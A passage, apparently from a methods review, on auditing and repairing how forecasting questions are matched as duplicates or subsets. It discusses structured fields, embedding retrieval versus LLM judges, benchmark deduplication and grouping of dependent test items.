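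Changing the task may help more than changing only the model. One model could decide whether the questions are equivalent, while another tries to describe an outcome for which they would have different answers. A person can check that outcome quickly. The auditor still needs a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree. Pairs flagged by any of these signals should form a separate group with its own weight, or the audit will overestimate how common errors are.

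### Repairing the matching

If the audit finds many scope errors, the most direct repair is to store the deadline, time zone, threshold and source in separate fields. The question-writing prompt in Bosse and colleagues already calls for a start date, a time zone and a resolution source, so the same step could save these as fields. *Two Models of Event Finality* proposes using such fields to find candidates and similar wording only to rank them. The best evidence that this helps is the restaurant test by Pavani and colleagues, where a ban on conflicting identifiers and a stricter cut-off together made the groups much purer. Forecasting questions would benefit less if they differ in definitions and exceptions, which are harder to put into fields.

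An auditor should find out which step loses true matches before replacing anything, because a better search may not help if the judge stays the same. Qi and colleagues trained an embedding model to recognise company names in different languages. With it, the search retrieved 77.0% of true matches, up from 53.7%. But the share in the final groups rose only from 32.5% to 33.3%, because the existing judge rejected 202 of the 208 newly retrieved matches.

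Recording subset relations gives the judge a suitable label for pairs like June and December. These pairs are common. Gebele and Matthes found almost as many subset relations as equivalences. The label also lets a system copy some answers safely. If the June question resolves YES, so does the December question, and if December resolves NO, so does June. But a NO for June doesn't determine the answer for December. A wrong subset label can still cause wrong answers, and Gebele and Matthes don't test whether offering the label reduces false merges.

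Knowing that questions are related may be enough for scoring forecasters. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Polymarket questions, instead deletes variants of an event with different deadlines or thresholds. In one of its examples, one market asks whether the Federal Reserve will cut rates by 25 basis points and another asks whether it will cut them by at least 50. If both markets concern the same meeting, they can't both resolve yes, so they are not duplicates. Deleting one makes the remaining questions more independent but loses the comparison between the two.

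Grouping keeps both questions and accounts for their relation in the analysis. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a statistical model that groups test items with similar embeddings and estimates how strongly their results depend on each other. It finds that the correction matters most when the dependence is strong and the groups differ greatly in size, such as 50 questions on one election and a single question on another topic. Wrongly grouping two unrelated questions doesn't remove either one or change any answers. But grouping can't fix a copied answer, and it may miss related questions whose embeddings are dissimilar.

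After a repair, the auditor needs a fresh sample of pairs. If someone adjusts a prompt or cut-off until it handles the first 300 pairs correctly, getting those pairs right no longer shows that the error rate is at most 1%.
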